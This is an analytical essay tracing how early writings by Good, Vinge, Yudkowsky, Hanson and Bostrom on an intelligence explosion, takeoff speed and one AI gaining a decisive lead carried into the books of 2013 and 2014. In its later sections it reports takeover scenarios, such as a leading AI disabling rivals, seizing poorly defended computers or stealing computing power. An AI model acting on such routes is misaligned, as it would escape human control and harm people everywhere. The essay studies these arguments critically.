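# Which pre-2014 arguments about losing control of AI survived into the first books

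## The early writings and the first books

Losing control of a machine more intelligent than people is an old theme in fiction but a newer subject of argument. Between the 1960s and 2013, a small number of mathematicians, philosophers, programmers and novelists debated it in essays, on mailing lists and blogs, and in a few academic papers. They asked how quickly such a machine might arise, what goals it would have, and whether anyone could confine it or give it acceptable ones. James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, retold the case for general readers in *Our Final Invention* in October 2013. Nine months later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) presented it as an academic treatise in *Superintelligence*. Comparing these books with the older writings shows how much of the earlier case they kept and how they changed it.

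### The writings before the books

The founding text is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by I. J. Good (1965), a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument fills one paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long, most of which deals with information retrieval, assemblies of brain cells and the theory of meaning. Good's own note, reproduced by the blog flyingpenguin in *Good 1964*, traces the paper to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. The paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and Good did not write it mainly as a warning.

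The danger is more prominent in the work of Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction novelist who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University. By his own account in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about the "Singularity" in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later he presented the idea at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and said it might come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. He quoted Good's paragraph and objected that Good had described the runaway process without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge listed human extinction as one possibility.

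Much of the debate over the following decade took place by email. The Extropians list was for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Max More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, dated its start to 1991 or 1992. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, who believed that nobody had kept the archive. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as notable members. Vinge joined a discussion of the Singularity there in September 1998, and a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) survives as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*.

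Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described his new mailing list as an offshoot of the Extropians list and reported a recurring complaint that the older list offered too little on what to do now. The SL4 list (short for "Shock Level Four") followed in February 2000, and its regular topics included superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. One of its sharp disputes came in May 2003, when Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, accused Yudkowsky's institute of ignoring the political process in its plans for safe AI. Yudkowsky (2003) answered him point by point in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

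That institute was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Yudkowsky also wrote a series of long online monographs. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates *Staring into the Singularity* to November 1996, *Coding a Transhuman AI* to 1998 and *Creating Friendly AI* to June 2001. His paper on coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for choosing an AI's values, followed in about May 2004.

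These texts take more than one position. In September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete, eight months after he published it. According to Timelines, he realised at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, calls everything he wrote on AI before 2006 obsolete. An early argument therefore needs a date as well as an author, because Yudkowsky changed his mind between 1999 and 2008 about whether intelligence brings morality with it.

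From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote mostly on blogs, first on Overcoming Bias, which Hanson started in November of that year, and from February 2009 on LessWrong. In late 2008 he and Hanson argued online about how abruptly AI would advance, and MIRI published the exchange as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in September 2013.

Bostrom came to the subject through academic philosophy. He wrote his first paper on it at the London School of Economics in a version dated 10 December 1997 (Bostrom 1997), and the *International Journal of Futures Studies* printed a revision the next year. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. That paper was about timing, but he raised the danger in *FAQ: superintelligence*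 (Bostrom 1998), a message he sent to the Extropians in August 1998. It named as "the big question" what people could do to make the arrival of superintelligence benefit humans rather than harm them. By 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he was treating the ethics of such machines as a separate subject from the ethics of existing automation.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre for large-scale risks and humanity's long-term prospects. It had close ties to Yudkowsky's side of the debate. According to *everything-list and the Singularity*, a message to another mailing list, the FHI sponsored LessWrong while Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote a survey together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Because the circles around the forum and the university overlapped, it is harder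 to say who had an idea first.

Arguments about losing control of AI were slow to reach conferences, journals and edited volumes. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The same year, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, included a chapter on AI that Yudkowsky had written in 2005. The philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the singularity in 2010, and in April 2013 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection with several contributors from MIRI.

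### Superintelligence, seed AI and Friendly AI

Superintelligence is one of three terms that appear in both the early writings and the first books. In 1997 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, and he counted social skills and wisdom among those areas as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book compares it with humans in general, defining it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The book also allows for a "collective superintelligence" made of many smaller minds. The 1998 text of Bostrom's paper had ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example).

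A seed AI is an initial AI of modest ability, built to improve its own design. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to Yudkowsky and describes a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it matches or surpasses human ability. Success would depend on the starting conditions, because the programmers write only the first version.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features he thought such a machine would require. The requirement that the goals *stay* good follows from the idea of a seed AI, a machine that rewrites itself. Such a machine could also rewrite its goals, so good goals in the first version don't guarantee good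 goals in later ones. When the Singularity Institute announced a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* to the Extropians in 2001, it listed topics including self-improvement and "wireheading", in which a system stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing its job.

### The books of 2013 and 2014

MIRI published two short books for readers without a technical background. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, which came out as an ebook on 1 February 2013. Stuart Armstrong of the FHI wrote *Smarter Than Us*, which followed in 2014.

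Thomas Dunne Books, a New York trade publisher, published *Our Final Invention* for a wider public on 1 October 2013. The 336-page book combines explanation and history with interviews, including ones with Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. It has fifteen chapters and 328 pages, including notes, bibliography and index. Bostrom wrote with scholars in mind, but the book also ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014.

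These were the first books on the subject only in a loose sense, because several others came before them. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and come to dominate them. Hibbard's *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) proposed publicly regulated machines whose basic motive is human happiness. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis forecast a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. J. Storrs Hall argued in *Beyond AI* (2007) for giving machines a conscience. Some of these writers were already known to participants in the later debate. Hibbard had argued with Yudkowsky by email, and the 1997 version of Bostrom's paper cites de Garis on hardware and borrows his word for an artificial intellect, "artilect".

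It is no clearer which book came first within Yudkowsky's circle. The Alignment Forum's page on *Creating Friendly AI* calls the 2001 monograph a "book-length document", though it had no outside publisher. Muehlhauser's ebook came out eight months before Barrat's book, *Singularity Hypotheses* six months before it, and the ebook of the Hanson debate one month before it.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of *Superintelligence* in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) wrote that work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. His examples included Omohundro's paper and Barrat's book. He judged *Superintelligence* clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of that work. He did not discuss Warwick, Hibbard, de Garis or Hall, so his review is better evidence that the book was good than that its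 arguments were new.

Books warning that machines might take over had been published since at least 1997, so Barrat's and Bostrom's books can be called first only in a narrower sense. Barrat's appears to be the first trade book mainly about the case made by Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Bostrom's appears to be the first single-author university-press treatise to follow that case from the growth of machine intelligence through to methods of control.

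| Date | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good, *Speculations* | Paper |
| 1993 | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Symposium essay |
| 1997 | Warwick, *March of the Machines* | Book |
| 1998 | Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Journal paper |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | Online monograph |
| 2002 | Hibbard, *Super-Intelligent Machines* | Book |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky on coherent extrapolated volition | Online paper |
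| 2005 | De Garis, *The Artilect War* | Book |
| 2007 | Hall, *Beyond AI* | Book |
| 2008 | Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives" | Conference paper |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky, debate on takeoff | Blog posts |
| February 2013 | Muehlhauser, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | Short ebook |
| October 2013 | Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | Trade book |
| 2014 | Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us* | Short book |
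| July 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | University-press book |

### Kept, reframed and dropped

This report counts an early idea as **kept** when a book reaches the same conclusion by substantially the same argument. Good's argument that a machine that designs machines would lead to an intelligence explosion clearly meets this definition. Bostrom quotes at length the paragraph where Good makes it, in his first chapter (excerpted on Bookmate), and Barrat quotes it too (in extracts from his book on a Roanoke College page).

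An idea counts as **reframed** if it appears in the book with a new name, different support or a different role. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at a higher clock speed, from a "strong" kind that would be qualitatively better. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insight at any speed. Bostrom repeated the dog example in his message to the Extropians, but called the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. The 2014 book calls them "speed" and "quality" superintelligence and adds a third kind, collective superintelligence.

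An idea counts as **dropped** if the book doesn't discuss it or mentions it only in passing. One candidate is the "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge attributed to Good and which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge thought that if people could follow such a rule, that might indicate how plausible it is that a superior machine would be kind to them. The rule isn't mentioned in the chapter titles of *Superintelligence* or the summary in its library record, but the book may still discuss it.

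One quotation is enough to show that an idea is in a book, but showing that it is absent requires a search of the text, notes, index and bibliography, under the old name and any likely new one. The main text of *Superintelligence* ends at about page 260 and the bibliography begins on page 305, and an older proposal may get only a sentence or two in the more than forty pages of endnotes between them. The index uses Bostrom's terms, so someone who looks up only "Friendly AI" could miss whole pages on the same problem under "motivation selection", his name for methods that shape a machine's goals. The bibliography can reveal an influence that the index does not, but an entry there proves only that Bostrom cited a work, and a monograph as long as *Creating Friendly AI* contains many separate ideas. A claim of absence also has to specify the edition. Barrat added a preface to *Our Final Invention*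 in 2023, which is not evidence of what he chose to include ten years earlier.

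## How fast a machine would pass human intelligence

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. This conclusion needs a premise that he left out, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. If the first redesign adds 10 per cent to the machine's original ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 per cent, however many redesigns follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make a similar objection to Good. They argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something it needs, such as computing power. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), called the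 missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

Good's paragraph also gives no timetable. Later writers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff", and call it hard, or fast, if it takes minutes to days. Anyone extending Good's argument to a hard takeoff had to argue both that the gains from each round of redesign would not shrink and that each round would be short.

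### From faster chips to self-rewriting programs

Yudkowsky worked out a timetable in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), the opening of which is reprinted in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Computing speed was doubling every two years, and Yudkowsky treated each doubling as two years of researchers' work. If AIs as capable as people took over the research, they would need two years to double their own speed. Running twice as fast, they would make the next doubling in one year, and later ones in six months, three months and six weeks. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky arrived at the year 2021 using the hardware of the day and an estimate of the brain's processing power.

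The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and nothing else. Chip designers also need factories and experiments, which would not speed up just because the designers did. Yudkowsky later repudiated parts of the essay and came to base his case mainly on software. He argued that an AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement, a process he called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the phrase and think he may have coined it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some writers now use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others use it only for a process that runs without people.

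Yudkowsky set out his reasoning on 23 June 2008, in a blog post that is now a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). He described intelligence as a kind of optimization, the ability to hit small targets in a very large space of possibilities. An engineer can deliberately arrange car parts into something that travels, which random shuffling would almost never do. Natural selection is also an optimizer, though a slow one.

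Yudkowsky distinguished an optimizer from what it produces. Natural selection produced dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, but its products hardly ever changed how selection itself worked. Cells and sexual reproduction were rare exceptions, and in his account everything went faster after each one. Similarly, people have accumulated science and technology using brains with the same parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected" level because it makes improvements without being improved itself. An AI that understood its own source code could also rewrite the part of itself that makes the improvements.

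For this reason he refused to extend past growth curves into the future. He thought those curves came from a nearly constant optimizer whose products accumulated at an accelerating rate. Once the products start to improve the optimizer, he wrote, you have to "fold the graph in on itself". He made this claim only for machines that can redesign themselves thoroughly. He could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years or so if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He also accepted that an AI too weak to improve itself significantly would get nowhere. He described his historical comparisons as "mere analogic reasoning".

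### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson replied the same day. He called Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism", meaning that the rate of progress depends mostly on changes to the optimizer. He had based his own projections on what economists already knew about innovation, while Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested. Hanson also thought the theory implied that the largest past accelerations came with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. That list leaves out farming and industry, which Hanson counted among the great transitions in growth.

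Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Hanson's could settle how fast a machine would pass human intelligence. Yudkowsky had a good reason to distrust past growth curves, since no earlier optimizer could rewrite itself, but he couldn't derive a new curve from that. Hanson had measured growth rates, but they came from economies run by human brains.

In November 2008 Hanson shifted the argument to a more familiar kind of feedback, in which tools help make better tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that picks tools useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance, and then why anyone should find the same plan more plausible for a small team of AIs.

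Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If a head start in self-improving tools could carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have pulled far ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

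The two men's disagreement comes down to four premises.

Hanson accepted that improvements feed back into the improver, but saw nothing new in this, because cycles of tools improving tools are as old as industry. Yudkowsky, who later replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", thought the difference was that such cycles had always left the human brain unchanged.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the feedback from self-improvement would last. Hanson wrote that "storms of mutual improvement" usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which selection pressure on our ancestors had been roughly constant and each equal step in ability did not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last.

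*A few large insights matter most.* Hanson called a product "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices, which lets the best competitor pull further ahead. He thought most useful technology was not lumpy. Yudkowsky agreed that lumpiness mattered, but gave more weight to how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve its next round of work. He thought this speed, and the advantages that build up from it, explained why human brains took over the world while the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart did not.

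*The insights stay with whoever finds them.* Hanson thought that farming and industry had given their winners a smaller lead over everyone else than earlier transitions had, mainly because information had become easier to copy. He expected shared standards to have the same effect in future. Yudkowsky answered that people share discoveries when they share values. He thought Engelbart had good reason to show the mouse to fellow scientists, but that AI projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate.

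The reply that Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged is fair, and it weakens the case as a precedent. But Hanson's point about small insights doesn't depend on Engelbart. If better AI requires thousands of separate discoveries, a machine that can rewrite its own code still has to make them or copy them from others, though it might do so quickly.

### Intelligence as an investment

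MIRI released *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page report by Yudkowsky, on 29 April 2013. Announcing it on LessWrong, Yudkowsky called it a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the 2008 debate. In it he restated the dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains each time it uses its intelligence to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms.

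Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in the pile. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky added that he did not mean this as an argument by analogy. An AI, unlike a heap of uranium, can look for ways around an obstacle, and nobody knew enough about minds to calculate an equivalent of *k* for them.

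Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In the first, an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, the easy discoveries run out, and even millions of artificial geniuses add little to the work of one. In the second, an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over the economy's intellectual work, and growth speeds up while people still have some time to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson had estimated that the world economy might come to double every one to twelve months.

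In an "intelligence explosion", the prompt *k* is well above 1. The first AI to earn lasting returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky's main evidence was again human evolution. He wrote that going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified". Fossils also record brain size much more directly than ability. In his LessWrong post, Yudkowsky interpreted the growth of hominid brains as a sign that larger brains had become more worth having, probably because their wiring had improved. He did not take it as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size.

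Yudkowsky sided with those who expected an intelligence explosion, but he ended the report with an open problem. He wanted each side to write down the curve of returns it assumed and say which historical observations would refute it. This was a considerable retreat from predicting a date in 2021, and it partly answers Hanson's complaint that the 2008 theory had no argument for its rankings.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

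In "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion", a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how long a machine would take to go from human level to superintelligence. He left aside the question of when machines will reach human level. He defined the takeoff as starting when a machine matches a typical adult who has the information and technology of 2014, and ending when it is far more capable than all of humanity combined.

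A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people could use existing laws and institutions but could not build new ones in time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and its outcome would depend on preparations people had already made. Bostrom admitted that neither a fast nor a moderate takeoff has any precedent. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took between decades and millennia.

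His argument that a takeoff would nevertheless be quick starts from one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort applied to improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Yudkowsky used the term in his 2008 posts. Recalcitrance is Bostrom's own word for how strongly the system resists improvement. He called the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure these quantities, but it does show that a takeoff can be fast either because recalcitrance is low or because optimization power grows quickly.

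Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system's intelligence, might fall just as a machine reached human level. Programmers might be missing a single insight and, once they found it, go straight from a poor system to a superhuman one. Or an AI might have two parts, a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner. While the reasoner gave worse answers than the specialised techniques, improving it would not improve the whole system. Once it overtook them, the whole system would begin to improve at the reasoner's pace.

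He also thought people might misjudge how close a machine was to human intelligence, and he quoted Yudkowsky at length on this (p. 70). People tend to put the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and all possible minds, the two are almost in the same place. An AI could look stupid for years as it passed the mouse and the chimpanzee, then cross what Yudkowsky called "the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month. This is a good reason not to expect progress to pause at human level. The month is an assumption, though, because the time needed to cross the gap also depends on how fast the machine is improving.

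Bostrom also expected low recalcitrance because of overhangs, which are stocks of resources that a machine could suddenly put to use. A *hardware overhang* exists if the world already has enough computers to run huge numbers of copies of the first human-level program. A program that ran on one personal computer could expand several thousandfold for a million dollars. A *content overhang* consists of existing text and data. Bostrom imagined an AI that understood what it read as well as a ten-year-old but read at a computer's pace, and so would master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

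An overhang, such as unused computing power or text, can speed up a takeoff only if developers haven't already used it. Developers who want a more capable system have strong reason to give it more computers and more text long before it reaches human level. Large language models learned from much of the internet while they were still well below human ability at most work, so the sudden gain from text that Bostrom described is no longer available in that form. An overhang also provides only a one-time gain, which can push a system past a threshold but can't keep it improving.

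Optimization power, the other half of the equation, has two phases. At first, people supply most of it, and a promising system attracts more money and researchers. Then the system may reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, any gain in ability also adds to the effort that produces the next gain. This is Yudkowsky's folded graph written as an equation. In Box 4 (pp. 75–76), Bostrom works out how it might behave.

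### The calculation in Box 4

Write *I* for the system's intelligence, *O* for the optimization power and *R* for recalcitrance, so that *dI/dt = O/R*. In Bostrom's first example, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*. The system does all the work itself and puts its whole intelligence into it, so *O = I*. Then

*dI/dt = I/k*, which gives *I = Ae^(t/k)*,

where *A* is the intelligence at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. It never becomes infinite, although Bostrom noted that the doubling time could be as short as seconds in some scenarios.

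The second example starts before the crossover, when outsiders supply a roughly constant effort, *c*. Bostrom assumed that the system's capacity then doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing power) and progress in software. This gives a growth rate of *c = (ln 2)/18*, or about 0.0385 per month, so *dI/dt = cI*. Since *dI/dt* must also equal *c/R*, recalcitrance must be *1/I*, which means the system gets easier to improve as it becomes more capable.

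At the crossover the system's own effort equals the outsiders' effort, so *I = c*. The total effort is now *c + I*, and dividing it by *1/I* gives

*dI/dt = (c + I)I*.

To solve this, start the clock at the crossover and separate the variables:

*dI/[I(c + I)] = dt*

*I/(c + I) = ½e^(ct)*

*I = ce^(ct)/(2 − e^(ct))*

Because *c = ln 2/18*, *e^(ct)* equals *2^(t/18)*. The system's intelligence has doubled when *I = 2c*, which happens when *2^(t/18)* is 4/3, at about 7.5 months. A second doubling takes another 4.7 months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.97 months, which the book gives as 17.9. At 18 months, *2^(t/18)* reaches 2, the denominator becomes zero, and intelligence becomes infinite in the equation. Bostrom added that physical limits would stop the growth before then.

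Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation has almost the same form as Bostrom's equation. Without the human contribution *c*, the equation becomes *dI/dt = I²*, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series of two years, one year and six months. Yudkowsky used the series as a forecast, but Bostrom wrote that his two scenarios were "intended for illustration only".

The result depends on the assumption that recalcitrance falls as *1/I*. Suppose instead that it rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R = aI* for some constant *a*. When the system relies on its own effort alone,

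*dI/dt = I/(aI) = 1/a*.

If the machine gets better at research exactly as fast as the research gets harder, the two effects cancel and its intelligence grows linearly. Outsiders' work adds *c/(aI)* to the growth rate, an amount that shrinks as the machine improves. The table compares the three cases, assuming that the machine works alone and its intelligence first doubles in 18 months.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
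|---|---|---|
| Falls as *1/I* | Becomes infinite after 36 months | Just under 3 years |
| Constant | Exponential | About 15 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Linear | About 1,500 years |

All three machines improve themselves, so self-improvement alone doesn't produce an explosion. Bostrom's most careful statement of his claim, that the feedback makes the takeoff faster "than it would otherwise have been", still holds. It is true even in the third case, because without the machine's own work its intelligence would grow only as the square root of time. His broader claim, that growth would be explosive under "a fairly wide range" of recalcitrance curves, requires recalcitrance to fall, stay level or rise only slowly. The starting pace matters too, since a machine whose intelligence first doubled in an hour would soon make large gains even if its growth were linear.

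Bostrom's reason for assuming that recalcitrance falls as *1/I* is also weak. An 18-month doubling implies that curve only if the human effort behind the doubling was constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort. Recalcitrance in those industries therefore fell less steeply than *1/I*. A gentler fall could still lead to runaway growth once the machine's own work is included, but the history of computer chips doesn't establish the curve in Box 4.

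Economists now study the same question by estimating how much progress in AI speeds up AI research. On 15 September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated, in what they called a rough calculation, that each one-point rise on an index of AI capability had recently made AI research about 9 per cent more productive. The effect was growing, but it was short of the 15 per cent needed for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers.

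### From certainty to likelihood

Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than Good's. Early in the chapter he wrote that a takeoff, if it comes, "will likely be explosive". By the end (p. 77) he considered a fast or medium takeoff more likely, but did not exclude a slow one, for two reasons. Nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level machine. The first such machine might also need expensive supercomputers, and if Moore's law had ended by then, its owners could not cheaply add more. Since his medium takeoff can last for years, the range he thought likely runs from minutes to several years.

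Others had hedged before Bostrom. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that an intelligence explosion "may" follow human-level AI, and Yudkowsky called the size of the returns an open problem a year before Bostrom's book appeared. Barrat kept more of Good's confidence, calling Good's paragraph "a simple and elegant proof" in the extract from his book that Gizmodo published. Some sympathetic readers were unconvinced even with Bostrom's qualifications. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, called the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in the book and did not accept it.

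Bostrom **kept** the intelligence explosion but did not present it as certain. He **reframed** the hard takeoff as one of three speeds, and supported it with an equation and overhangs instead of Yudkowsky's history of optimization. The main text of the chapter does not name Hanson or discuss his claim that progress consists of many small insights from many people. Bostrom's equation includes the outside world only as a source of effort. He discusses the copying of ideas between rivals in the next chapter, where he considers whether one project could gain a decisive lead.

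Bostrom also dropped the word "singularity", which Vinge and Yudkowsky had used for the whole subject. On page 2 he complained that people used it in many confused senses and that it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations", and he chose "intelligence explosion" instead. Box 4 still uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense, for the point at 18 months where the curve becomes infinite.

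## One dominant AI or many, and how it would gain power

Machine intelligence could grow very quickly without any one machine ruling the world. Hanson thought growth could become extremely fast, but he expected many firms to share in it. Other early writers often inferred domination directly from speed. In the 2008 debate, Hanson summed up their worry: a small team of AI minds, or even one, would rapidly improve itself and take over the world. That worry combines three claims: takeoff is fast, one project gets far ahead, and the leader can take over.

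The leader might also choose not to dominate the others. Hanson originally called some innovations "unfriendly" because they would let one competitor dominate the rest, and Yudkowsky objected that he didn't use the word that way. His comment, printed in the ebook of the debate, argued that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about. Hanson then reworded his post.

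In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked first whether the leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and then whether it would use that advantage to form a "singleton". He had already defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), published in a journal in 2006, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The agency could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone had reason to enforce. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies had already grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into states and international bodies. A breakthrough in AI was only one of the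 ways it might happen.

### From a fast takeoff to a decisive lead

Bostrom's book starts its argument from takeoff speed. If the takeoff is fast, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second begins. If it is slow, several projects will probably go through it together, and perhaps none will ever be far ahead. With a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

Whether one AI project comes to dominate depends as much on its initial lead as on how fast AI improves. Bostrom estimated likely leads from six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country trailed the first by roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for a missile with several separately aimed warheads. He concluded that leads of a few months to a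 few years are typical. Companies that publish research and hire one another's staff might stay closer together than these two hostile governments did.

Bostrom argued that even a moderate takeoff could produce one winner. In his example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader has a six-month head start. Each project's AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought the leader could use those three months to disable its competitors and make its control permanent.

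With these numbers, a leader more than three months ahead would finish before its rival reached the crossover. Five of the six Cold War gaps were longer than that, but only three would be long enough if the final stage took a year. The example therefore depends on very rapid growth after the crossover, which is the most disputed part of the case for a fast takeoff.

It also depends on how much the rival can copy. Bostrom accepted that imitation helps those who are behind, but only if they stay close, just as a racing cyclist loses the shelter of the rider in front by falling too far back. A leader might move to methods that its rivals could not use, or sabotage their work. An AI would also keep secrets better than a company, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe. That advantage only comes once the AI is doing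 most of the work, because until then the people running the project can leak its methods or leave.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed other things that affect the size of a lead. If firms depend on each other for supplies, or own large shares in each other, one firm's success also benefits the others. Competitors may each find a niche and survive, and governments may stop one of them from winning too much. Yudkowsky added that a lead could also grow, because the first AI to seize poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Bostrom mentions antitrust law and expropriation but focuses mostly on timing and secrecy.

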